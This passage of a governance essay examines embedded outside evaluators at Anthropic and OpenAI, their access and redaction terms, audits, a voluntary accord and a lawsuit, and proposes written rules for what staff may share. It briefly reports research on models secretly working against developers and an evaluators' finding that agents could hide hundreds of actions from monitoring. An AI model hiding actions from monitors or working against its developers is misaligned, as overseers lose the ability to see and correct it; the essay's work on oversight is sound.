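Anthropic has come closer to this promise. It gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the internal design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly question them without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic's other partners have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing part of a risk report, needs approval to publish.

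OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors on 16 November. It chose four organisations and gave each a specific task:

- Apollo Research examines whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it.
- METR looks for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Goodfire studies the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
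- Transluce checks the quality and coverage of some of the company's alignment tests.

These are useful subjects, and the assessors get to see unreleased models and internal records, but they have far less access than employees. None of them can read OpenAI's Slack messages, and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to an outside researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could deter the people with the most useful warnings. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

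The assignments also leave out much of what Amodei described. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. An assessor could find that a monitor misses dangerous behaviour without learning who knew about it or who decided to keep using the model. Transluce may come closer to answering such questions in early 2027, when a planned follow-up would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

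OpenAI's terms for publishing have at least improved. METR (2026) disclosed that its June post on the GPT-5.6 Sol model needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each placed a researcher inside OpenAI to study its monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

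The November agreement lets Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions and bars OpenAI from removing a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as essential. But Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Requiring confirmation or independent evidence is a reasonable protection against publishing rumours, but it works better for facts about models, which Apollo can test, than for facts about who ignored a warning.

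### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November shows that an outside group can learn a lot about a lab, though the public may see little of it. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's pace of improvement had doubled, but the estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and that, according to METR, the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

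Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). That is a serious reason, since faster development by others would increase the danger METR was investigating. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and a reader can't tell how much each reason influenced any particular redaction.

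The report covers how fast the models are improving, not who decides how to respond. McCandlish also said the project was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised. But the findings still bear on Anthropic's decisions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. McCandlish promised a company report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against that policy. Outsiders can therefore measure part of the time Anthropic takes to decide by counting the days from 5 November until the company gives a signed answer. They won't know when its own staff first saw the same evidence, which may have been much earlier.

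### Audits, the accord and the courts

Illinois will require audits from 2028, so outside review should depend less on a company's invitation. Auditors will learn more about accountability if they follow a few real decisions from the first test result to the final signature. If they only check that the company has a framework and published the required documents, a lab could pass even if nobody inside it knows who can stop a launch.

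Auditors also need to know which document to check a company against. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and worries that companies can write one document for the law and another for actual use. An auditor who checks only the legal version may miss that the company broke a promise in the version its staff follow.

The Illinois requirement may not last until 2028 in its present form. Wiblin reports that Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill barring states from requiring independent evaluations, safety plans or incident reports, and later said it would rewrite this part. According to WPXI, Amodei called on 30 November for federal law to require both embedded evaluators and testing by government agencies or licensed organisations. He also wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas.

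The voluntary White House accord also commits its signatories to independent assessments of their safety controls. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its four assessments support this commitment. The assessments may well satisfy the accord while falling short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. A company could also choose narrow assessments or ignore the results, because the accord has no penalties.

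A court can require a lab to disclose more. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and that its culture put growth and rapid development before "safety and accountability" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI has called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot and promised stronger safeguards. If the case goes far enough for the state to obtain internal messages and question executives, it could reveal who received the early warnings and what they did. But that would take a long time and come after the harm, so it is a poor substitute for regular checks.

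| Outside check | What it examines | Does it examine who decides? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's embedded staff at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | It can, because practices are within its scope |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessments | Models, training, tests and monitoring | No, though Transluce's follow-up may partly do so |
| METR's November review of Anthropic | How fast models are improving, and why | No |
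| Illinois audits from 2028 | The company, as a legal requirement | Only if auditors trace real decisions |
| White House accord | Safety controls, with oversight by a board committee | Possibly, but the company chooses how |
| California's suit against OpenAI | What the company knew and did | Yes, if the case reaches internal evidence |

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change how companies behave. She wants mandatory repairs and a "clear allocation of responsibilities", so that evaluations don't become a checkbox exercise. The imaginary lab would therefore enter each outside tester's finding in the same list as internal ones, with an owner and a deadline, so that it counts towards the measure for corrective actions.

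### Written rules on what staff may share

Labs have real secrets, and some matter for safety. A new model design may be worth billions to a rival, and it may also make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. Anthropic keeps architecture off limits even to METR because it considers the risk of a leak high. At OpenAI, Mia Glaese wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR wouldn't get enough access to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Both concerns were reasonable, and staff had to settle them while OpenAI was still writing its rules for such investigations.

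Written rules would have helped whichever account of the dismissals is true. If Korbak had a page listing what he could tell METR and which apps he could use, he could have followed it, or OpenAI could have shown exactly where he didn't. Korbak himself now wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. A lab could give each assessor and each employee who works with them the same page before the project starts:

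| Item | A possible rule |
|---|---|
| Share freely | Test results, incident logs, monitoring records, and who made or delayed a safety decision |
| Ask first | Details of training methods, and documents that mix safety findings with trade secrets |
| Do not share | Customer data, legal advice, model weights and full architecture |
| Who answers requests | A named person outside the product and research teams, within one working day |
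| Channel | A company system that both sides can use and that keeps records |
| Honest mistakes | No punishment if the employee reports the mistake promptly |
| Serious breaches | A written explanation that identifies the rule and the information, with a right of appeal to a board member |

Anthropic already has a rule of this kind for METR, telling employees to share information except in listed categories. OpenAI instead has a list of approved employees, and a conversation needs permission unless the company has already allowed it. Both systems protect secrets, but Anthropic's is easier for a junior engineer who notices something odd and doesn't want to ask permission to mention it.

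Some conflicts will remain. If a secret design makes a model harder to monitor, an assessor who can't see the design may miss the most important fact about it. Without explaining how the design works, the lab could let her test how well people can follow the model's reasoning before and after it is introduced. If the results are worrying, the lab could show the design to one assessor who agrees not to work for a rival for a year.

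A lab could also abuse the rules by classifying every embarrassing fact as something staff may not share. The person who answers requests should therefore log every refusal and the reason for it, and assessors should be free to publish the number of refusals and the general subject of each.
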